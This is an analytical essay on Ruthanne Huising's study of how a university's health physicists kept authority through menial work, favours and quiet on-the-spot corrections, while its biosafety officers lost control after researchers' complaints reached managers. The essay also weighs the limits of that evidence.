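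The health physicists dealt with professors too, but on their rounds they mostly met post-docs, students and technicians, who handle the materials and whose habits largely decide whether a laboratory complies. In many laboratories they bantered a little with the researchers about sport, politics or the weather. Researchers got used to seeing a health physicist working near their benches and asking whether they needed anything.

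Health physicists also had a defensive reason to get on with junior people. If they upset a graduate student, the PI would hear about it at the next laboratory meeting and might step in, so graduate students had some of the professor's authority behind them in any dispute with a safety officer. The biosafety officers' strategy of cultivating the PI overlooked the fact that most PIs formed an opinion of them through junior people in the lab.

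### Favours and what came back

The health physicists gave researchers labour, time and occasionally space, but rarely changed a rule to suit anyone. They cleaned up small spills that researchers were supposed to deal with themselves, took people for medical care after accidents, and looked into leaking sinks. When dirty exhaust filters were interfering with the fume hoods in several laboratories and a contractor would have taken days to come, the most senior health physicist climbed into the vent room and changed them himself, a hard, filthy job that required no knowledge of radioisotopes.

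Huising watched a more public favour at a meeting about the biology department's plan to move several laboratories. Administrators and professors spent 70 minutes discussing the chemicals and biological materials. The biosafety officers would not move the materials themselves, did not trust graduate students to do it, and did not think professors would supervise reliably, so the department would have to hire expensive technicians and consultants. When the meeting turned to radioisotopes, the chair asked the health physicist whether they should book another session.

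He answered that he would finish in less than five minutes. He said he trusted the students and the faculty because he worked with them every day. The department would set a date and stop all work with radioactive material two days before the move. His group would survey the laboratories when the work stopped and check the packaging the next day. They would then move the material and set up the new laboratories so that people could start immediately.

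The people responsible for the other materials were angry with him, but a professor and the department's administrator thanked him, saying, "You are the only one who ever sticks up for us." He later told Huising that the professor had become welcoming and supportive of his work in the laboratory.

His offer included a two-day halt to experiments. Simply ordering the halt could easily have started an argument, but he presented it as a condition of a quick move. His colleagues still had some reason to be annoyed, because he succeeded partly by making them look obstructive. They may also have been right that chemicals and live biological materials needed outside technicians, and the study does not follow the moves to see whether anything went wrong.

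In another case, a demanding professor had to move into a smaller laboratory during renovations. He asked a health physicist whether he could borrow the health physics group's basement room in an adjacent building. Within a few days the group agreed to lend it to him despite the inconvenience, and they moved his refrigerators and other equipment themselves. The professor later told the health physicist things about the faculty, his own department and other departments that the health physicist called invaluable. When the professor retired, he thanked the health physicist, who replied that the professor did not understand how much he himself had helped.

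By contrast, when the manager of a planned research institute told a biosafety officer what the institute would do, the officer spent 90 minutes going through the requirements for licences, waste, signs, training and storage. The manager had no written instructions, so he took notes furiously and finished with a list of 19 tasks, all of which he would have to do himself. The officer may well have been right on every point. Scientists called this the "shotgun blast" approach, and the new institute's laboratories later complained about how hard it was to get information.

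Both groups tried to make scientists depend on them. The biosafety officers did this by being the only people who knew the requirements, which irritated researchers because not knowing them was one more obstacle. The health physicists made themselves useful, so scientists with a leak or a spill thought of them first. According to Huising, most scientists felt indebted after such help, and they put up with small annoyances and gave the health physicists information or concessions when they needed them.

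She says openly that this was deliberate. The health physicists expected the ties to be useful in later struggles within the university, and they managed how scientists saw the relationship. She calls the resulting compliance "not truly voluntary", although she defines relational authority as the capacity to elicit voluntary compliance. The two statements are consistent if scientists felt they were choosing to cooperate while the health physicists arranged the conditions in which they chose. A practical worry is that someone who follows a rule in return for clean filters may not understand what it is for, and may stop following it when the health physicist who helped them leaves.

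The evidence that health physicists did favours is stronger than the evidence that scientists returned them. Huising saw the speech at the meeting, the thanks afterwards, and the man climbing into the vent room. But she was told about the supportive professor and the invaluable gossip by the health physicists who benefited, and they had every reason to believe that their methods worked. She does not show that a particular favour led a scientist to obey a particular safety rule. That would be very difficult to show, because the point of such an exchange is that nobody keeps track of who owes what.

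Favours also take time. When Ramil started in safety, she wanted to write her old colleagues' procedures and fix their protocols for them. She warns that if an officer does too much for one laboratory, word spreads quickly and the rest soon expect the same. With so many laboratories, she had to switch to templates and guidance that researchers could apply themselves. The health physicists avoided some of this trouble because they gave every laboratory the routine service and did bigger favours only when something had gone wrong or somebody was moving. They must also have had enough staff to visit more than 100 laboratories a fortnight. Huising does not say what that cost, or what the same service would have cost for the biosafety officers, who had about twice as many laboratories.

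### The case for giving menial work away

Sociologists have generally expected professions to do what the biosafety officers did. In the 1950s, Everett Hughes described how professions "hive off" their dirty and unskilled tasks to lower-ranking occupations, and Huising took her title from his phrase. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott argued that occupations win and keep control of an area of work through abstract knowledge. On this view, menial work is a liability because clients who see an expert hauling drums may doubt the expertise, and hauling takes time from work that only the expert can do. Abbott also described professionals sorting their clients, as the biosafety officers did when they dealt with the professors themselves and left students and technicians to others.

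This advice suits professionals whose clients come by choice, because showing knowledge can be enough for people who already want help. These professionals also lose little when clients ignore their instructions. A dentist whose patients never floss, for example, gets more dental work. Safety officers, however, need laboratories to comply in order to justify their jobs.

Huising's finding partly contradicts the theory. Delegating menial work did protect the biosafety officers' image, as Hughes would have predicted. They wore office clothes and were never dirty. But their image did not get scientists to follow instructions, and the officers lost control of some of their tasks after complaints reached managers. The health physicists looked less like professionals but kept all of their work. If a profession most needs control over its own work, the menial tasks were worth keeping in this case.

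The conclusion comes from one pair of groups, and Huising sets limits on it. The scientists outranked the officers, and she suspects that expertise alone would more often be enough with clients of lower status. Pharmacists, doctors and lawyers also work with established assistants who already do the menial tasks and would not simply hand them back. In those professions, she recommends making sure the assistants pass on good information about clients, which is roughly what the junior biosafety officer was trying to arrange with the contractors. But some surgeons in a study she cites did not accept this division of labour and regarded menial work as part of looking after a patient properly.

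### The gypsum plant

Huising compares the favours to an older finding by the sociologist Alvin Gouldner, who studied a gypsum plant in upstate New York in the late 1940s. *Alvin W. Gouldner and Industrial Sociology at Columbia University* (Chriss, 2001) describes a plant that had employed generations of the same local families. Its managers were relaxed about lateness, absences and long lunches, and might ignore a worker "borrowing" a tool. Gouldner called this the indulgency pattern. In return, workers gave managers cooperation and loyalty, which gave managers a kind of control that the rules did not.

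In both places, people who received more than they were strictly owed gave something back. The plant's managers relaxed the rules for people below them, whereas the health physicists did favours for people above them through their own work and left the rules unchanged. This difference matters a great deal for a safety officer, because letting scientists store isotopes in an unlocked fridge to win their goodwill would sacrifice the safety that the goodwill was meant to protect.

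Gouldner's plant was also strict about safety. Chriss reports that its safety rules were more numerous and complex than its other rules, and that even minor first aid required an official report. Workers accepted this because they wanted to avoid injury, and managers because they thought a safe plant was a productive one. Neither group supported the no-smoking rule, which fire insurers had imposed. Everybody ignored it, and workers put out their cigarettes only when managers warned them that an inspector was coming. Many of Eastern's scientists saw safety rules much as the plant's workers saw the no-smoking rule. This may be why the health physicists needed favours to get their rules followed, while the plant's managers could simply enforce theirs.

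The plant's arrangement did not survive a change of manager. Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy* describes how senior management appointed "Vincent Peele" to succeed the lenient "Old Doug" and raise production. Peele enforced the neglected rules, formalised job descriptions and required more reports from supervisors. The workers eventually went on a wildcat strike, one their union had not authorised. A newcomer can easily end an unwritten understanding, and may not realise what purpose it served until it has gone.

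Leniency can also work by supporting an identity people value. Anteby (2008), in *Identity Incentives as an Engaging Form of Control*, studied a French aeronautic plant where managers quietly let workers use company materials and tools, on company time, to make objects for their own use. He argues that this was a form of control that worked through the workers' sense of who they were. The same may have been true to a small extent at Eastern, where a health physicist's help mostly gave scientists more time to work as scientists.

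### What it cost the health physicists

The health physicists dressed for physical work and carried tools more often than laptops. Huising remarks that researchers would probably have been surprised that the man checking a sink trap under a bench had a PhD in nuclear medicine. *Contextualizing Dirty Work*, a paper on stigmatised occupations, distinguishes physical taint, such as contact with rubbish or danger, from the social taint of serving others or dealing with disreputable people, and from moral taint. The health physicists had physical taint from the waste and some social taint from serving the scientists on demand. The paper also warns that such work tends to fall to people who are already marginalised, and that others then come to see those people as dirty too. At Eastern, the work fell to well-qualified specialists whose predecessors had chosen to keep it. A safety office that gave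 it to its most junior staff might get the stigma without much of the influence, since those staff would have no power to withhold licences and no place in department meetings.

Researchers called the health physicists a "nuisance" and worse. They were happy for the health physicists to work quietly in the background, and grateful for their help with a spill or a missing source, but resented being asked to change anything. Some researchers grew friendlier over the years, but laboratories constantly take in new PIs, post-docs and students. These newcomers often lacked basic respect for the health physicists, who had to start again with each of them.

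Several of the health physicists seem to have accepted this. One thought that colleagues who refused to move a drum of waste were afraid of seeming less important, and he did not care what others might think of him for moving one. Another, whom Huising calls Mike, went to a laboratory to announce new waste procedures, and a professor introduced him by saying, "This is Mike, and he is here to tell you about some bullshit." Mike knew that the researchers laughed and made jokes after he left, but he said that was life and he still had a job to do.

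## Correcting scientists in private instead of citing them

The researchers who joked about the health physicists also broke the safety rules, usually without meaning to. Students and post-docs come and go, so some people in a laboratory know the procedures much better than others. People also forget their training, slip back into old habits or skip a step when they are in a hurry. When Eastern's health physicists found a lapse, they generally didn't write it up but corrected it on the spot with whoever was at the bench, which kept most cases at the base of the enforcement pyramid.

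### The needle in the trash

One health physicist found a contaminated hypodermic needle in a laboratory's trash, without a protective container. Huising calls this a serious potential danger, presumably because the needle could have pricked whoever emptied the bag.

A researcher told him, "This is what we were told to do," and added that the training had been confusing and badly delivered. He listened for several minutes, then said that they needed to move forward. Everyone in the laboratory would have to repeat the training, and he would call his office to arrange it. She would have to correct the mistake herself by moving all the sharps from the bag to a proper container, which he would leave her along with some extra bags.

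The researcher apologised and liked the idea of more training, but she kept complaining that laboratories got too little information about waste. He heard her out, conceded that she might have a point, and left his number. A few days later he checked with the laboratory's manager, and within a week his group had retrained the laboratory. The university's managers never heard about it, and Huising says such incidents were common.

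The health physicist listened first and learned that the researcher had probably misunderstood the rule, so training was a sensible remedy. He did not argue about who was to blame, but he made her sort the waste, whereas his colleagues often cleaned up small spills as a favour. Huising does not explain the difference. Perhaps a researcher who has sorted sharps by hand is more likely to remember where they go.

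In Huising's analysis, this kind of correction gives both sides the same understanding of the problem, changes how somebody works and repairs relations afterwards. Sometimes the officer has to work differently, as when the health physicists had to teach the waste rules again. The conversation can be short. Another health physicist told a researcher that the front of a container of P32, a radioactive form of phosphorus, was "hot" and needed wiping down with cleaning fluid.

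The biosafety officers checked on laboratories only at the annual inspection, so their corrections were official reprimands. The reprimands over biological sharps upset researchers so much that they went to the managers.

### Coffee cups and beer

A coffee cup in a laboratory's trash suggests that somebody has been drinking where drinking is forbidden. "You balance the small things with the big things," one health physicist told Huising, and said he would not take a coffee cup too far. The health physicists still raised such things immediately with the people in the room. They visited the laboratories almost weekly, so they could tell whether a cup was unusual or part of a pattern, and they adjusted what they said accordingly.

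The biosafety officer who found the six-pack of beer in a laboratory fridge had no such basis for comparison. Without talking to the researchers, the officer hurried to the PI and treated the beer as a serious issue that needed dealing with "right away". The beer should not have been there. But a PI who gets an urgent visit about holiday beer may respond more slowly to the next one, and the researchers had learned that this officer would go over their heads. The head of radiation protection told the committee designing the new rules that his group took a minor infraction to the PI only if it became "a regular thing".

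Huising and Silbey recorded a conversation on that committee in which two senior administrators distinguished a half-drunk coffee cup on the counter from a cup in a trash can by the laboratory door, which may only mean that someone finished a coffee on the way in. Clutter was similarly hard to judge. A facilities coordinator described a motor that had melted and dripped hot plastic within inches of some computer packaging, which nobody would have listed as a hazard. A professor replied that some students just lived more cluttered lives, and warned the committee against becoming "hygiene police". Both were right, and a checklist with a line for clutter would not have helped an inspector tell dangerous clutter from harmless clutter.

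Health physicists also used what they knew of each researcher to choose between teasing and a threat. Teasing presumably works on someone who cares what their labmates think. The health physicists would have been able to back up a threat, since they managed the licences. But Huising gives no example of a serious threat, so it is hard to know how often they made threats or whether they ever carried one out. She also reports that some laboratories did not care about compliance and never would, but she does not describe what the health physicists did about them.

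This kind of judgement is easy to get wrong. A joke that a confident post-doc laughs off could humiliate a student in her first month. The health physicists' corrections, which included teasing people in front of colleagues, were private only in that they stayed inside the laboratory. Often everybody there knew about them.

### The laboratory door

Health physicists required any laboratory with radioactive material to keep its doors closed at all times, and locked when nobody was in. Biosafety officers required the same of laboratories at level 2 or above on the four-level scale of biological risk. Both groups wrote the rule into laboratories' internal licences and explained it in training sessions and inspections.

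Researchers hated having to keep laboratory doors closed. They were constantly leaving with their hands full to put things in freezers, wash glassware or fetch materials from storerooms. One said that people in her laboratory would have to get up to close doors about 40 times a day, and asked if the university could make the doors shut automatically. She also thought the rule was dangerous, because someone opening a door while holding chemicals is more likely to spill them. Many researchers propped the doors open.

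When a health physicist pointed out that a door had been left open, a researcher protested that she would be locking and unlocking it all day. Others in the room joined in. He smiled and said he knew, but this was the rule for anyone who wanted to use these materials. She said she would try. He grinned, pointed at her and warned that he would be watching. Over the next couple of days he looked in again and waved to the researchers, who had heard about the telling-off.

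The health physicists could sympathise convincingly because the rule was a nuisance to them too. They had to put down their packages and manoeuvre carts through the closed doors, and when a door was locked they had to wait or come back later. They also touched the same doors as everyone else, so any contamination on the doors affected them as well. When they made routine deliveries of radioisotopes, they would remind the researcher, while he or she signed, to lock the material in the freezer and close the doors.

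The biosafety officers inspected once a year and admonished any laboratory whose doors were open. Each time, the researchers complained to one another and to their PIs, but not to the officers, who did not know that the rule was unpopular or why it was hard to follow. When the new management system arrived, several researchers asked why the doors had to be closed and whether they could comply another way. The department coordinators took the matter to the EHS manager and asked the specialists to name the regulation that required closed doors.

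The biosafety officers admitted that there was none. They had made the rule themselves, on their professional judgement. The coordinators recommended abolishing it, and the policy changed after a debate that produced a seven-page operating procedure. Every "Door must be closed" sign on the university's level 2 laboratories was replaced. One biosafety officer said that this "undercut our authority". Huising (2014), in *The Erosion of Expert Control Through Censure Episodes*, describes a more general pattern in which an alleged breach leads people to question an expert's practices, and the expert eventually loses legitimacy.

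The health physicists' rule provoked the same complaints but survived, which doesn't necessarily mean they handled it better. One researcher reasonably asked them why the doors needed to be closed if the radioisotopes were already locked in a fridge. Huising says they settled the question within the laboratory but doesn't give the answer. She describes them explaining, in general, that radioactive material has to be contained. She does not report anyone asking them to name a regulation, so it is unclear whether their rule had any more legal backing than the biosafety officers' rule.

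Sympathy therefore protected the rule from scrutiny, which was good only if closed doors made people safer. The study cannot settle whether they did. If the researcher who worried about spills was right, the health physicists were charming people into working slightly more dangerously. Doors that shut themselves might have removed much of the quarrel, but a complaint that ends with a joke in the laboratory does not reach the department that repairs doors. Huising does not say whether anyone installed self-closing doors.

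It is also unclear how often the doors were closed. Huising says that achieving compliance "even momentarily or somewhat regularly" took continual discussion, and that the health physicists accepted this often-repeated conversation as an important part of their job. They would not have needed to repeat it so often if people had kept the doors closed.

### The case against discretion

Scholars of regulation have long distrusted officials who decide for themselves when to enforce a rule. In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey summarise the classic objection that uncontrolled discretion makes enforcement lax, inconsistent and influenced by considerations unrelated to the law. Agencies may end up serving the interests they were set up to control.

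It is easy to imagine this happening at Eastern. The health physicists had lent their basement room to a professor who then told them useful things about other departments, so citing his laboratory would have been awkward. The study doesn't show that they went easier on him than on anyone else, but if they wrote nothing down about anyone, favoritism would be hard to detect.

One health physicist told Huising that if you fix a problem in the laboratory, nobody complains, "there is no record", nobody outside knows, and you keep a good reputation with the researchers. Some of these benefits go to the researcher, but the good reputation is the officer's. Huising advises professionals in large organisations to manage their relations with clients closely enough "to keep managers out of their business". She argues that this protects expert decisions from politics, financial pressure and clients'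 demands. That is reasonable when the expert's judgement is sound, but a manager would need the missing records to check whether it is.

Private correction can also keep others from learning. The researcher with the needle said the training had been confusing. If she was right, people from other laboratories who had sat through the same session might also have been throwing needles in the trash. The health physicists retrained her laboratory, but Huising does not say whether they changed the course for everyone else. They talked to each other constantly, so the lesson may have spread within the group. But it had no obvious way to reach the biosafety officers, whose own rules on sharps were confusing many of the same researchers. The drains show where this can lead, since people were breaking the law years later because of the specialists' unexplained advice about particular sinks.

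The committee designing Eastern's new rules argued about this. One member, whom Huising and Silbey call Frank, pointed out that one person could get five oral warnings from five different people for the same problem and never have to fix it, because nobody would know it was a repeat offence. A lawyer then asked how many of those present spent most of their time on chronic problems, and about half did.

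People from the laboratories still wanted no record of minor lapses because they feared that the system would add up trivial incidents and automatically escalate them into serious ones. The coordinators and laboratory directors worried about Frank's problem but accepted that the work had to get done. The rules left safety staff to decide when a discussion of a minor incident became a warning, and nobody would record the incident unless it came up in an official inspection. Each laboratory's safety representative, a student or technician, did a weekly check, and those results also stayed out of the database.

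This also undermined the committee's plan for each department to build up its own "common law" about which incidents were minor and which were serious. Courts can build on earlier cases because somebody has reported them. Huising and Silbey observe that Eastern's system recorded only the most unusual cases, not the ordinary exceptions. The university's lead lawyer worried that the exceptions would "gobble up the rule".

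### What scientists give in return

The argument for private correction is that people who have not lost face keep talking to the officer and accept the next demand. Eastern provides some support for each part of this argument, but less for the later parts.

A researcher who can fix a mistake at the bench does not have to explain it to a professor or a committee, and so has less reason to deny it. The researcher with the needle first defended herself, then apologised once the health physicist offered her a way to put things right. She might have kept defending herself if he had been writing a report, but this is uncertain because the study has no matching case in which a health physicist cited someone for the same thing.

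Written reports do not always get faults fixed either. In October 2008, safety staff at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) inspected a chemistry laboratory and sent its professor a report with 31 findings, including that people were not wearing lab coats. About two months later Sheri Sanji, a 23-year-old technician, was working there without a lab coat when she suffered fatal burns from a chemical that ignites in air. Prosecutors later charged the professor with offences that included failing to correct unsafe conditions the inspection had found.

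According to Huising and Silbey, about half of the findings concerned things like missing signs, absent first-aid equipment, poor waste tags and badly secured gas cylinders. The lab coats were one item in a long list. An officer who came back on each of the next two days to see who was wearing one might have done more good, though this is a guess. But prosecutors could argue that the professor had been warned because somebody had written the warning down, and a friendly word at the bench would have left them with very little evidence of that.

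The evidence that scientists kept talking to the health physicists is better. Researchers asked them for help with spills and with a missing radioactive source, neither of which reflects well on a laboratory. They also complained about the doors directly to the health physicists, while the biosafety officers heard the complaint only through the managers. Some of this was probably because the health physicists were there more often. After a case like the missing source, an outsider would also want to know which problems the group considered too serious to keep to itself, but Huising does not say.

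The study is least clear on whether people complied better afterwards. The laboratory with the needle agreed to be retrained, and the researcher with the open door said she would try. Huising, who was there, reports that researchers tried to follow the requirements, but she did not count repeat offences, so we cannot tell whether fewer needles ended up in the trash the following year.

Silbey describes biologists and chemists responding differently to the regulation of their laboratories, so identical treatment may not suit both. That is a reason to treat laboratories differently when their work differs, but not to go easier on one because its members are friendly. An officer who relies on personal ties may find it hard to tell which they are doing.

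### When a private correction is no longer enough

Huising does not say when a health physicist should stop handling a problem quietly and report it. The head of radiation protection's rule of thumb was to go to the PI when a minor infraction became regular, but he did not say how many times that was. He also told the committee that his group wanted to know which problems it should take to a PI, so the threshold was apparently unclear even to them.

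The rules that Eastern finally adopted, which Huising and Silbey quote, give a fuller answer based on harm, repetition and intent. A minor incident is unintentional and isolated, causes no harm and poses no immediate risk. An incident is moderately serious if it is a limited repeated or systemic failure, or if it poses a moderate immediate risk without causing significant harm. It is very serious if the failure is persistent or extensive, or if a single breach is intentional, causes significant harm or threatens to do so immediately. The university would monitor records of all moderate and serious incidents.

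By these definitions, the needle was probably not a minor incident. It could have injured somebody that day, and if the training was at fault, the failure was partly systemic. The health physicist's remedies were among those the rules recommend for a moderately serious incident, which include an oral warning and retraining, but there was no record of the incident.

Without records, it is hard to tell whether someone is repeating a mistake, as Frank had pointed out. The health physicists' shared memory of each laboratory partly solved this, because they could have noticed if the same person made the same mistake twice in a month. But the other people who corrected the laboratories, including the coordinators and the safety representatives, did not share that memory, and it would be lost when the health physicists retired.

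Intent is even harder to establish. The head of radiation protection described one of the three cases that had gone to the university-wide committee in his time. A scientist had been deliberately breaking the rules and had "foolishly put it in an email", and the university's president eventually recommended dismissal. An officer in the lab rarely has such evidence, and someone who breaks a rule on purpose can always say that the training was confusing.

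Some problems need a report because nobody in the laboratory can fix them. Huising and Silbey found that many chronic problems at Eastern involved broken sashes on fume hoods, faulty eyewash stations or too little space. The facilities department handled the repairs and was notoriously behind. An officer's sympathy won't repair an eyewash station, so somebody has to put in a request and chase it. Eastern's rules eventually took this into account by requiring the people judging an incident to consider how far it was under personal or institutional control.

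These tests all require judgement. The rules set no "mandatory sentence", and each department's committee uses its professional judgement to classify an incident. Huising and Silbey joke about how hard this is. When the lead lawyer edited the committee's draft, its members were so offended that they stopped taking part for a long while, and nobody could have said at the time whether this was a minor, moderate or serious incident. No study at Eastern compared laboratories under different thresholds, so the case for this threshold rests on common sense.

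An officer could keep some of the benefits of both approaches by recording the fault without the researcher's name. If the officer had noted only that a needle turned up in the trash and that the researcher blamed the training, the safety office would have known to check the course, without embarrassing her. An unnamed record would not catch a repeat offender, and in a laboratory of six people it might not hide who was at fault.

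## What happens when scientists' complaints reach managers

Private correction kept most problems inside the laboratory, out of managers' sight. This mattered little to either group of specialists until Eastern appointed managers who took over much of their work and began to hear complaints. Huising listed the complaints that researchers in the 71 shared laboratories made during her fieldwork. Seven were about the health physicists, who settled all of them in the laboratory. Thirteen were about the biosafety officers, who settled two. The other 11 went to managers, who acted on them.

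### What the researchers complained about

Huising uses "complaint" broadly, to cover questions and doubts as well as grievances. Researchers asked the health physicists how to recalibrate a Geiger counter, how to report a spill and how to close down a laboratory that had used radioactive material. Their biosafety complaints included questions about how to set up a laboratory, how often to disinfect an eyewash station, what to do about a smell of mould, and how a level 2 laboratory differed from one rated "2+". They also asked what may go down the drain, which the coordinators eventually answered with their sticker.

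She says that researchers complained repeatedly, so each of the 20 entries is probably a topic rather than a single occasion. She does not say how many people or laboratories raised each one, so a complaint shared by half the biology department would look the same in her table as one from a single persistent laboratory manager.

Three topics appear on both lists, which is the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison. Researchers complained to both groups about licences that took several weeks, closed doors and the disposal of sharps. Both groups settled the licence complaints in the laboratory. The health physicists also settled the complaints about doors and sharps, but those made to the biosafety officers went up to managers. This fits Huising's explanation quite well, because licensing was the one part of the job in which the biosafety officers gave laboratories hands-on help.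 They described themselves as "facilitators" of the process, and could apparently calm researchers down when working alongside them.

Two of the complaints about the biosafety officers concern mould and faulty air pressure. These are problems with the building, and even an officer who got on very well with the scientists would have needed somebody else to fix them. The health physicists' list has nothing similar. If we leave these two complaints out, nine of the remaining 11 about the biosafety officers still reached managers.

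### The dispute over biological sharps

The sharps complaint concerned needles, pipettes and broken glass contaminated with biological material. The biosafety officers had handed their collection to a contractor, who required laboratories to put them in large red boxes lined with plastic bags and leave the boxes in the hall outside the door. (Huising does not remark on it, but this put more large objects into corridors that the city wanted clear.)

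At the annual inspections, the biosafety officers found many problems. Some waste boxes were overflowing or held old waste. Outside one laboratory, emptied boxes had stood for so long that students were using them as garbage cans. Some laboratories had the wrong boxes or lacked the bags that mark waste as a biological hazard. Another had put sharps coated with chemicals in a box for biological sharps. The officers formally reprimanded the laboratories.

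The researchers were angry because they did not know what they were supposed to do. One laboratory manager explained that the rules differed for sharps carrying chemicals, biological material or both. The manager would get everyone trained and then learn that the bags should be a different colour. "If you want compliance, you have to have some standards," they said. The manager was asking for one rule that stayed the same, whereas safety specialists often assumed that laboratories wanted advice tailored to them.

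The biosafety officers offered little help between inspections, so researchers might have to wait a year to ask them in person. The researchers complained to managers instead. The managers investigated, took the task away from the biosafety officers and asked the health physicists to do it. The health physicists agreed in exchange for more staff and money. Huising calls this a significant blow to the biosafety officers' credibility.

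The reform was supposed to move routine work from the specialists to the academic departments, but in this case managers moved it from one group of specialists to another. They presumably chose the health physicists because that group already had a system for packing, storing and shipping waste and was in the laboratories anyway. The health physicists, who had declined to write down their knowledge, ended the dispute with a larger job and a larger budget.

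Huising does not report what happened to the sharps afterwards. Even if more needles ended up in the right boxes, that would not show that good relations were responsible, because the health physicists also had extra resources for the task. Her account does not mention anyone offering the biosafety officers the same resources to collect the sharps themselves.

### How a question becomes a censure episode

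Managers who want to depend less on experts face what Huising calls a control paradox. To replace the experts, even partly, managers need them to explain the knowledge that makes them hard to replace. Experts rarely agree to this, so attempts to reduce an organisation's dependence on them tend to fail.

Eastern's new EHS manager ranked above both groups but had neither group's expertise. The specialists complied only on the surface. An order to write everything down would probably not have helped, since a manager who does not know the work cannot easily tell what a thin manual leaves out.

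Researchers' complaints gave the managers another way to intervene. In her 2014 paper, Huising calls the process that followed a "censure episode." The rough reconstruction below draws on both her papers.

When a researcher asked why a rule existed or said that it was unclear, the complaint used to stay within the laboratory. Now the management system has meetings, jobs and routines that pick up such complaints. Someone then presents the specialists' practice as a breach of a goal that everyone already accepts, such as that laboratories should be able to find out how to comply. Once the practice counts as a breach, people outside the profession are entitled to ask the specialists to justify it, even if it is decades old and has worked well for most of that time.

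The experts must then put their answer in writing. Managers can compare it with what laboratories say is feasible and ask for changes. After that, someone with general administrative skills can apply the procedure without the experts, and the department can take over the checking.

For example, after complaints from the new research institute, whose manager had left a briefing with 19 tasks, managers asked the biosafety officers to write down the procedures for setting up and moving a laboratory. Laboratory managers could then look these up and largely bypass the biosafety officers.

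Each of these requests was reasonable, which probably made them hard to refuse. A specialist can put off writing a comprehensive manual for years by citing other work, but it is much harder to refuse written steps to a laboratory that is trying to obey the law. Huising cites Harold Garfinkel's 1956 article on "degradation ceremonies", the public denunciations by which a group lowers someone's standing. Censure episodes are gentler because they criticize a practice and nobody has to call the expert incompetent, but a group of experts that goes through enough of them still loses standing.

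The biosafety officers lost discretion and some of their oversight after managers found problems with their policies on containment, protective equipment and waste. Managers required them to write standard procedures that took account of how laboratories worked. The officers could no longer use their discretion to advise each laboratory differently on handling biological materials and treating waste, and they had to explain how they decided a laboratory's risk level. The departments took over waste oversight and could assess questions about licences, security and laboratory moves.

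### The coordinators as go-betweens

Huising's 2014 paper presents this as a negotiation among several parties, which depended on the new posts Eastern had created. The EHS coordinators did much to end a standstill between managers and specialists.

Before the reform, a researcher who was confused about biological waste had few people to ask except the biosafety officer who had issued the rule. Afterward, the department had a coordinator whose job was to find out. Coordinators were embarrassed when they couldn't answer, so they wanted the specialists' advice in writing. At their weekly meetings, they could discover that a complaint from one laboratory was a problem in six departments, which made it much easier to take to a manager.

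Besides passing complaints along, the coordinators themselves asked for the legal basis of the closed-door rule and recommended abolishing it. Huising says they changed the practice to make things easier for researchers. They had some incentive to do so, because the academic departments had hired them and getting rid of an unpopular rule would have pleased their colleagues there.

Asking for the legal source of a rule is a good way to find out whether anyone remembers why it exists, but a poor way to decide whether to keep it, since a precaution can prevent accidents without any law requiring it. Eastern employed biosafety officers partly for their judgement about such precautions. Huising does not describe the arguments about risk behind the seven-page procedure, so it is hard to tell whether the university dropped a useless rule or a useful one that its authors defended badly.

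The coordinators could have asked the health physicists the same question, but they seem not to have, because no researcher brought it to them.

### Whether writing things down was a loss

Huising writes from the point of view of the professions, which see losing control over their own work as a defeat. But the university had promised the EPA clear, written and repeatable procedures, and by that standard the reform succeeded when the biosafety officers lost that control. It succeeded much less with the health physicists, whose knowledge mostly remained unwritten.

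The laboratories also benefited, since the sharps complaint and the new institute's complaint were both requests for clear instructions, and tailored advice had gone badly wrong over the drains. Biosafety has another reason to write things down, because many of its practitioners are old. The officer in Issues in Science and Technology gives an estimate that 54% of them are over 50, and mentions a survey suggesting that six times as many are over 70 as under 30.

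The same officer, however, is sceptical about how much written procedures can achieve, because carrying them out takes skill that people gain mostly on the job. An administrator with the new procedure for moving a laboratory would know the steps, but might not notice that a particular freezer held something the procedure did not cover. Eastern reserved its biosafety officers for unusual cases like this, but they can help only if somebody recognises the case as unusual and calls them.

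The loss may not have been permanent either. *What we do in the shadows*, an interview study of expert workers in a centralised and digitalised organisation, describes how they regained control through what it calls "stealth work". They complied strategically while working around the system, drew on the legacy of their earlier control, and concealed how much control they still had. Huising's account of biosafety officers ends too early to show whether the officers did anything similar.

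### Other explanations for the difference

Huising considers several explanations besides menial work and good relations. One is that germs are harder to manage than radioisotopes. During the Second World War, scientists worked out precautions for the kinds of radiation used in laboratories, and the dangers have not changed much since. Most radioisotopes are easy to find after a spill, and researchers can wipe them up with household cleaners or cover the area until the material has decayed. Many biological materials are just as easy to deal with, but a few pathogens and toxins pose dangers that nobody fully understands, and living material multiplies instead of decaying.

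Huising replies that the known risks are not substantially different, and that the greater unknowns should if anything have strengthened the biosafety officers' claim to authority. This is a fair answer about how dangerous the materials are, but it does not address how easily researchers can dispute the hazards. A health physicist can settle a dispute by holding a Geiger counter to a container, while a biosafety officer has no comparable instrument to show that bleach has not worked. Researchers who can see the evidence for an instruction may complain less about it, regardless of who gives it or how often that person visits.

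Workload is another possible explanation, since the biosafety officers had about twice as many laboratories. Huising answers that all the complaints she examined came from laboratories that both groups oversaw, and she considers the number of complaints less important than where they went. The two groups therefore faced the same scientists, but they did not have the same amount of time for them, because the biosafety officers also had to cover all their other laboratories. Workload cannot explain why the biosafety group first gave away its menial tasks, since only a handful of laboratories used biological materials at the time. It might still explain some of the unanswered questions decades later.

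The groups' founders decided how each would divide its work. Huising says their reasons do not affect her main finding, because the health physicists' routine gave them influence whatever the reason they adopted it. But a founder who likes being in laboratories may also hire people who do. If the health physicists got on with researchers because of the kind of people they were, then giving the biosafety officers a waste cart would have achieved less than the study implies. The health physics group was also 28 years older, so researchers had had longer to get used to it.

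Huising treats the two groups' legal mandates as the same, which is more doubtful than she allows. Eastern's radiation committee was registered with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency for nuclear materials, while several of the main American rules on biological research are only conditions of funding. A health physicist may therefore have found it easier to answer a researcher who questioned their authority. EPA rules could also have made a difference. Three of the 11 complaints that reached managers were about liquid waste and drains, which the coordinators were already investigating because of those rules, so managers were likely to take them up anyway.

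None of these explanations accounts for the whole pattern. Researchers grumbled about both groups but complained to managers about only one. Something about how the health physicists dealt with people probably kept complaints in the laboratory, but the study doesn't show how much of the difference this explains.

### Quiet laboratories and safe laboratories

Huising set out to explain how professionals keep control over their work when their clients have not chosen them. Her count of complaints that reached managers suits that question, because such a complaint could reduce a profession's independence. The count shows which group kept its independence and whose clients stayed quiet, but not which group's laboratories had fewer injuries or infections.

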